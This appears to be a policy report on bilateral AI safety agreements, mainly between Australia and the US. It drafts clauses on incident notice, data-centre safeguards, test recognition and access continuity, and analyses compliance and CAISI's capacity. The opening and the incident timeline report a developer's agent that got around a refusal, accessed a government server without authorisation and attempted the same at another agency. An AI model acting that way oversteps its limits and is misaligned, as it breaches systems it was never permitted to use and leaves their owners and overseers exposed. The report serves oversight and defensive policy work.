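Many definitions of a serious AI incident would exclude the Medicare case. Nobody died, no essential service stopped, and ministers called it minor. But the case revealed two things Australia needed to know: a government server had an open vulnerability, and an American agent had got around a refusal. The trigger should therefore be unauthorised access, whatever the damage. It should also cover attempts, because the agent's failed effort at the Institute of Health and Welfare was an early sign of the same behaviour.

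The clause also needs a shorter deadline for vulnerabilities that attackers can still exploit. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said AI had cut the time between the detection of a vulnerability and its exploitation from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to Head Topics. Even if his figure is only roughly right, three days is too long to wait before disclosing an unpatched vulnerability in a government server.

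Weak draft:

> The Participants will endeavour to inform each other of significant AI incidents in a timely manner.

Strong draft:

> A Party shall notify the other Party's listed contact within 72 hours of discovering that an AI system has (a) gained or attempted unauthorised access to a computer system in the other's territory, or (b) caused or nearly caused death, serious injury or the failure of an essential service there. If an attacker could still exploit the vulnerability involved, the Party shall send a warning within 8 hours. Discovery occurs when any official or contractor has reasonable grounds to believe that the event took place. The first notice need contain only the known facts, and a full account shall follow within 30 days. The recipient may share the notice with anyone who must repair or defend a system, but neither Party shall publish it for 14 days without the other's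 consent. A Party may withhold intelligence sources, but not the fact of the incident or the steps needed for protection. A Party that misses a deadline shall explain the delay to the other's responsible minister within five working days.

These duties fall on governments, so the contract with the developer must repeat them for the company. The remedy in the contract can be stronger. Australia could protect a company from penalties if it reports on time and withdraw that protection if it reports late. This would give the company's lawyers a reason to recommend disclosure when they might otherwise advise silence.

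The limit on publication protects both sides. Information Age reports that government staff in Canberra worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Fourteen days is long enough to repair most systems without allowing either government to hide the incident.

### Safeguards on hosted chips and weights

The operator of the data centre has to carry out the safeguards, so the governments should promise to make them a condition of the permissions the operator needs. The duty would start when the operator installs a model whose weights the developer has not published.

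Weak draft:

> Data-centre operators should maintain appropriate safeguards, consistent with applicable law.

Strong draft:

> (1) Each Party shall require, as a condition of its licences and permits for listed data centres, that the operator keep the developer's misuse monitoring on and require two authorised people to approve any copying of model weights. (2) The operator shall report suspected theft, or any loss of monitoring, to both Parties within 24 hours. (3) The Parties shall keep site security plans secret. Customer records shall stay in the host country unless its law permits their transfer. (4) The operator may interrupt monitoring for up to four hours for emergency repairs if it records all use of the model. (5) If the operator does not correct a breach within 30 days, either Party may order it to stop running the model.

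The draft gives the host the same reports and the same power to stop the model as the United States, which an American licence alone would not do. American officials may object that a host could use paragraph 5 to pressure an American company in an unrelated dispute. Limiting the power to a written list of breaches would address most of that concern.

Monitoring also raises a privacy problem for the host. If doctors use the model, the developer's staff could read patients' details while looking for misuse. The rule on customer records covers transfers abroad, but the contract should also limit who may read a flagged conversation inside the country.

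### Recognition of tests

For now this duty would fall mainly on the middle power, since the United States requires no test before release. Once Australia's planned regulator begins testing models, American developers would save time if it accepted CAISI's measurements.

Weak draft:

> The Participants will work towards mutual recognition of AI evaluations.

Strong draft:

> 1. If a listed institute has tested a covered model on a listed subject by the agreed method, the other Party's regulator shall accept the measurements within 15 working days of receiving them, or give written reasons for refusing.
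> 2. The regulator shall receive the full report in confidence, and shall decide for itself whether the model may be used.
> 3. The regulator may require a new test if the developer has materially changed the model or if new evidence casts doubt on the result.
> 4. Either Party may suspend recognition of an institute that does not let the other's staff observe its tests once a year.

The first listed subject could be a model's ability to carry out a cyber-attack. Recognition should not automatically extend to audits under the White House Accord, because until the companies agree on common methods, two auditors could test the same model differently and reach incompatible conclusions.

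### Continuity of access

A continuity clause deals with a sudden cut-off like the one in June 2026. It would require the US government to give notice before it restricts a model, and the developer to provide its customers with a replacement service.

Weak draft:

> The Participants recognise the importance of reliable access to trusted AI.

Strong draft:

> (1) The United States shall give Australia 30 days' notice before restricting the supply of a covered model to a listed hospital, utility or public body, and shall exempt Australia's AI Safety Institute from the restriction. (2) If someone is using the model in an attack, the United States may restrict supply at once. It shall give its reasons within 24 hours and review the restriction every seven days. (3) Australia shall keep the notice secret until the restriction takes effect, but may tell the listed bodies what they need to know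 to prepare. (4) During a restriction, the United States shall allow the developer to supply the listed bodies with its best earlier model.

The short list of recipients partly answers the American objection to warning every customer. Paragraph 4 is the remedy, because a hospital with last year's model can keep working. The contract should add a refund.

### The drafts applied to the Medicare incident

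Suppose these clauses had been in force between Australia and the United States since January 2026, and that OpenAI had signed a contract with Australia repeating the duties on access and incidents. The clauses would require 20 working days of access before release, incident notice within 72 hours of discovery, and 180 days' notice of exit. Australia's listed contacts would be a duty desk at the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber-intelligence agency, and the AI Safety Institute.

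| Australian date, 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI or Washington would have owed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | Nothing yet, because nobody had discovered the entry |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI recorded the entry | A warning from OpenAI within 8 hours if the vulnerability was still open |
| 15 August | Australia had heard nothing | OpenAI's 72-hour notice to both contacts |
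| 18 August | Australia had heard nothing | Washington's notice, if OpenAI had told a US agency on 15 August |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public inbox | Notice already 26 days late |
| 14 September | Services Australia was checking the report | OpenAI's full account, 30 days after the first notice fell due |

Without the contract, the agreement between the governments would probably have changed nothing. There is no public evidence that any US agency knew of the entry in August, and the US government would have had no duty to report what it did not know. The most important deadline in the table, 15 August, binds only OpenAI.

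The access clause would not have helped either, because it applies 20 working days before a release and the company was not releasing this internal prototype. Australia could ask for access before a developer lets any unreleased agent use the open internet, but companies run such agents constantly in training and would never agree to wait four weeks each time. Requiring developers to tell partner institutes about their controls on those agents is more realistic.

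A deadline that runs from discovery would also not have shortened the almost eight weeks OpenAI took to notice. The contract could require the company to check the records of internet-connected agents within 14 days. On that schedule, OpenAI would have found the entry by 3 July and reported it by 6 July, 66 days before it did. However, the retrospective review covered billions of runs, so the company would have to rely on automated monitoring, which misses some cases and raises many false alarms. The "reasonable grounds" test should keep most false alarms from reaching Canberra.

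If Washington had given notice of withdrawal on 12 August, its duties under the agreement would still have continued until 8 February 2027. The exit clause should also preserve the duty to report anything discovered before that date, and the contract with OpenAI should contain the same rule.

### Drafting failures

A text that promises tests of "frontier models" without defining them invites a dispute over each new model. The word "released" in a definition would exclude the Medicare agent. A computing threshold has a different weakness, because developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. If the line is 10^26 training operations, a model trained with 8 × 10^25 falls outside it, even if better methods have made it more dangerous than last year's models above the line. A definition based on performance lasts longer:

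> "Covered model" means any AI model, released or not, that a developer or either institute has found to perform at least as well as a model listed in Annex A on two of the agreed tests. The institutes shall update the list every six months. If they cannot agree, the existing list remains in force.

The last sentence prevents either side from ending the duty by refusing to update the annex. The updates also need to remove older models from the list, or the clause will eventually cover every cheap chatbot.

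An agreement that relies on the American term for AI could also change in scope when Washington changes its definition. On the day of the Accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows, and asked for a proposed federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard. Governments rename their testing bodies as well, so each listed body needs the words "or its successor" after its name.

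An agreement can also fail because nobody reads the notice. OpenAI had an address for Services Australia, but staff checked the inbox only once a day and had no instruction to alert the rest of the government. The annex should list a desk staffed day and night, with a backup, and require it to acknowledge a notice within four hours and inform the AI Safety Institute within 24 hours. Officials should send a test message twice a year, since telephone numbers change and people leave. According to Head Topics, Albanese has said that national standards due by the end of 2026 will prescribe how companies must notify the government. The agreement should use the same channel.

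Security exceptions weaken safety clauses the most, because they can cancel a duty that the rest of the text states clearly. A typical one would let a party withhold any information whose disclosure "it considers contrary to its essential security interests". A government could rely on those words whenever an incident revealed a vulnerability that its intelligence services wanted to use. A narrower exception would let it withhold particular details for 14 days if a named official signed the decision, and would require a new signature for each extension. The two governments could also tell each other every year how often they had used the exception.

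## Checking compliance and responding to withdrawal

Few governments will announce that they are abandoning an AI safety agreement when they can let it lapse. Developers stop providing early access to their models and notices arrive late, while officials keep meeting. A middle power that wants to react in time has to measure what the agreement delivers and know which responses it can sustain.

### A yearly scorecard

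*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes verification as anything that gives one party more confidence that the other is following the rules. The report covers treaties that limit AI development and assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars hiding a violation. A bilateral agreement on testing is much easier to check, because Australia would know when its testers received a model and the release date is public. Incident notification is harder to check, because a party that receives no warning can't tell that one was due until somebody else reveals the incident.

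A middle power could learn most of what it needs to know from four numbers a year. Suppose Australia and the United States had signed only the weak drafts from the previous section. Those drafts contain no targets, so Australia sets its own. The figures in this example are invented.

| Measure | Australia's target | Result for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Major releases tested beforehand | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 (38%) |
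| Median access before release | 20 working days | 2 working days |
| Incidents notified within 72 hours | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Meetings held | 4 | 4 (100%) |

Neither government has broken this agreement, even though Australian testers got five of the year's eight major models no earlier than customers did. The governments promised only to "explore" early access and "endeavour" to report incidents. Their officials met every quarter, and neither side gave notice of withdrawal.

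The scorecard can make the agreement look better than it is if officials calculate it carelessly. Australia's testers had the three models for 1, 2 and 15 working days. The average is 6 only because one developer gave them much more time than the others, so the median of 2 is more representative. If Australia counts the five untested models as zero days, the median falls to zero. "Major release" should include any covered model that a developer supplies to customers, even a small approved group. Otherwise, a restricted launch like that of Claude Mythos 5.1 would not count.

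The incident figure is a best case, because it leaves out incidents that Australia never heard about. American state law may help Australia find some of them. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, from January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If New York shared the dates of those reports, Australia could see whether a company had told New York first.

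The perfect score for meetings illustrates an old argument about compliance. Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in 1993 that governments mostly try to keep their agreements, and that many failures come from vague wording or a lack of capacity. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that compliance is often high because the agreements ask for little that governments would not have done anyway. The scorecard should therefore record the reason for each failure. Of the five failures in the invented year, only the two in which Washington asked developers to wait suggest bad faith. In two others, CAISI had no staff free for a planned joint test, and in the fifth the Australian institute was too busy.

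### Whether CAISI can keep an American promise

CAISI's budget is small, and published figures for it differ. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, while Lee and Hedlin give $15 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the difference to a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which CAISI has in addition to the $10 million Congress provided for the year. UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

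Congress has given CAISI the same $10 million for three years running, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill that a House committee approved unanimously would raise this to $20 million and write CAISI into law. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, agreed at a hearing in July that CAISI could use more money, since the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector.

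CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. The White House removed Collin Burns in April 2026, four days after he took over. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the director of NIST has been acting head since. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained about the two departures in a letter to the commerce secretary. A foreign institute trying to agree on a testing plan would have dealt with three heads between April and August.

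In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, adds that CAISI continued to test models internally. NIST still published the joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI in July, but in November the Associated Press still described publication as stopped. Public reports are useful to a partner partly because they show that CAISI is still doing the work, without the partner having to ask.

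The executive order also directed the Treasury and two security agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of one of those agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). A middle power that signs an agreement with CAISI could find that the NSA holds the results it wants.

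CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI had an informal reporting line to the White House. Critics of this arrangement fear that White House officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others argue that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

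Events in June give the second argument some support. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government restricted the model, but Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the decision. Officials inside the White House might have more influence. But for a middle power, it matters whom those officials report to. Kratsios signed Japan's technology deal, while Cairncross's office reportedly asked developers to make British testers wait. A CAISI official who reports to both could get a foreign partner a quick decision on access, though they might decide to refuse it.

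If CAISI fails to meet its commitments because it lacks staff, penalising the United States will not help. The partner country could instead lend it two testers or pay for a joint evaluation, and ask for a yearly count of completed tests in return.

### Responses and what they cost

Consultation takes little effort and is the right first step when the cause of a breach is unclear. It needs a deadline, perhaps 30 days, or the two sides will still be discussing the breach when the next model is released.

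A government can also publish the scorecard without revealing any test result, so it need not break its confidentiality terms with developers. The numbers would be useful to American politicians who already dislike sudden restrictions. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), five senators asked the administration how it would avoid disrupting access for allied users. They noted that the government had negotiated out of public view for 18 days before it fully lifted the June order against Anthropic. But publishing could embarrass the White House or a developer and make them less helpful.

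A middle power offering capital or a data-centre site can deliver it in stages. Suppose it approves a one-gigawatt site in five equal yearly phases, each conditional on the previous year's score. If early testing stops after the second phase, the host has given up only 40 percent of the site. But investors dislike uncertainty and may choose another country. Washington can also deliver chips in stages. Withholding a phase also penalises the American operator, which may have had no part in the breach, though it would then have a reason to complain to the White House. Once the host approves the last phase, it has nothing left to withhold unless it keeps something that needs regular renewal, such as a power contract.

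Reciprocal suspension, in which the middle power stops performing its own duties, is risky when those duties protect people. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements in which AI chips would verify compliance but could not enforce it. If one state broke such an agreement, the others would probably stop verifying and complying too, which would leave everyone in more danger. Similarly, if Britain stopped telling American developers about faults in their models, British hospitals would be among those using the faulty models. A government should instead suspend something that does not affect safety, such as a purchasing preference for American products.

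Leaving the agreement harms the middle power more than any other response, because it ends whatever cooperation still works. It hurts Washington very little if the agreement covers only testing. Buying fewer American models would hurt Washington more. The senators warned that sudden cut-offs could lead foreign governments and companies to adopt Chinese models instead, and noted that the shares of one blacklisted Chinese developer roughly doubled after the June order. But diversifying suppliers takes years, and Chinese models also carry risks.

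### When a threat is believable

A threat influences Washington only if Washington expects the middle power to carry it out. Carrying it out after a breach hurts the middle power immediately, and the middle power can make up the loss only if Washington returns to compliance in later years.

Suppose the agreement has five years left, and Australia loses 6 in some common unit for each year without early testing. If it accepts the breach, it loses 30. Australia has threatened to block a data-centre site, which would lose it 8 in investment. If blocking the site has an even chance of restoring compliance, the expected loss is 8 plus half of 30, or 23, which is less than 30, so Australia would block it. If the chance is only one in five, the expected loss is 8 plus four-fifths of 30, or 32, and Australia would do better to accept the breach.

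In general, let *C* be the cost of responding, *L* the loss from accepting the breach, and *p* the probability that the response restores compliance. Responding is worthwhile if

*C* + (1 − *p*)*L* < *L*, which simplifies to *C* < *pL*.

American officials can estimate these numbers too. If they conclude that responding would hurt Australia more than accepting the breach, they can ignore the threat, even if a minister repeats it.

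A response is more likely to succeed the more it hurts the United States. If the United States gains 20 from the breach over five years and would lose only 10 with the site, it will probably accept losing the site. If it would lose 25, it has a reason to comply. A middle power therefore needs a response that hurts the United States badly without doing much harm to itself, and few middle powers have one. Australia might lose only 1 by publishing the scorecard, so publishing would be worthwhile even with a one in ten chance of success.

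Threats also weaken as an agreement nears its end. With two years left, Australia would lose only 12 by accepting the breach. If it blocked the site, it would lose 8 and, even with a 50% chance of success, save only 6 on average. Australia should therefore negotiate the renewal while at least three years remain.

The model leaves out reputation. A government might carry out a threat at a loss to convince its other partners that it means what it says. The model also leaves out American retaliation in unrelated areas, which would raise *C*, possibly by a great deal.

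### What Britain and Canada can do without American models

A middle power can also prepare for an American withdrawal by working with other middle powers, so that a breach or an exit does it less harm. Britain and Canada, for example, renewed their partnership on AI security on 13 October 2026 (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026).

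Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will work on compatible security standards, share more information on AI risks and on making their societies more resilient, and expand technical cooperation between their institutes. Comparing this with the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) shows what has changed.

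| Subject | May 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Will put measures in place for exchanges and secondments | "Exploring staff exchanges" |
| Testing | Will create ways to share expertise | Regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and methods; "exploring" coordinated evaluations |
| Computing power | Will share resources, including UK AISI's priority access to a British research facility | Not mentioned |
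| Sensitive information | Not mentioned | Five Eyes channels where appropriate |
| Standards | Will exchange information | Will develop compatible standards that allow recognition |
| US institute | Joint research programme | Not mentioned |

The provisions on standards and sensitive information are stronger than before. The staff provision is weaker, because the governments are now exploring what they said in 2024 they would arrange. Computing cooperation has continued separately. A British minister's answer, published by Westminster Brief, mentions a partnership from December 2025 involving the UK's National Supercomputing Centre. Neither text mentions pre-release access or sets a number that a scorecard could use.

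Even without American cooperation, the two institutes could test open-weight models, including the leading Chinese ones, and compare their methods by testing the same model. They could examine models from the Canadian developer Cohere before release if the company agreed. They could also warn each other about incidents in their countries' hospitals and power grids, whichever country the model came from.

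They could not examine a closed American model before its release. New York has a similar problem inside the United States. Engadget reports that the state's new testing programme has more than 80 scientists and can use a $500 million computing partnership, but can study only what companies disclose publicly.

### Passing information to third countries

Britain could still help Canada by passing on what it learns from American models, if the rules allow it. Intelligence services generally follow a third-party rule, under which a recipient needs the sender's permission to pass information on. The sharing clause drafted above applies the same rule to test results.

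A strict rule can leave people exposed, however. Suppose CAISI tells UK AISI that an unreleased model can exploit an unknown flaw in hospital software that Canada also uses. If Washington takes a week to let Britain warn Canada, Canadian hospitals remain vulnerable for that week. The agreement could let Britain immediately give listed contacts in Canada the advice needed for protection, such as disconnecting the software, but require American consent to reveal the model's name or how the attack works. Britain could share anything in between after 24 hours if the United States had not objected. The contracts with developers would need the same rule. A clever reader could still work out the flaw from the advice, so the list of contacts should be short.

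The Five Eyes channels in the British-Canadian text offer a secure way to send such warnings. The Five Eyes are the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which have shared intelligence for decades. Germany, France, Japan and South Korea are not members. Because the United States is a member, it would be awkward for Britain and Canada to discuss American restrictions there, and they should keep an ordinary bilateral channel for that.

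### Whether matching agreements can grow into a wider regime

Middle powers have begun to sign very similar agreements with one another. Australia's memorandum with Britain provides for information sharing, joint research and support for the international network of testing institutes (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Australia and UK strengthen partnership safe and secure AI*). Australia's 2026 memorandum with Canada covers much the same work (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Australia and Canada agree strengthen cooperation AI safety*). Britain and Canada have renewed their partnership, so each of the three countries now has an arrangement with the other two. Britain and Germany also agreed in 2026 to cooperate on research, testing and standards (Government Technology, *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security*).

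Bilateral agreements have sometimes spread from two countries to many. In 1860 Britain and France signed a trade treaty in which each promised the other any better terms it later gave a third country. Other European states negotiated similar treaties, and tariffs fell across much of the continent without a general conference. The network weakened from the late 1870s, when governments began raising tariffs again.

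A similar promise in AI agreements would give Australia 20 days of early access if Washington granted that to Japan. But the promise would also make Washington more reluctant to give Japan that access. An easier way to bring in more countries is to use the same definitions, test methods and sharing rules in every text, and to let other states join. Ten countries would need 45 agreements to connect every pair, and if each had its own rule on third countries, officials would struggle to know whom they could warn. The members' laws would not have to match. Liu suggests that states can use different rules and technical mechanisms as long as these produce equivalent security and accountability.

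Agreements with the United States are more likely to divide the partners, because a country that Washington favours with early access risks losing it by joining a common complaint. Britain is a possible example. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that other countries became interested in working with UK AISI after it evaluated Anthropic's Mythos. Access to American models therefore makes Britain a more attractive partner, but also gives it a reason not to offend Washington on its partners' behalf.

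Sharing scorecards would make it harder for Washington to play its partners off against one another. If Britain, Canada, Australia and Germany recorded the same four numbers, each could see whether Washington was treating it worse than the others. When one of them reported an incident, the rest could also see which warning they had missed.
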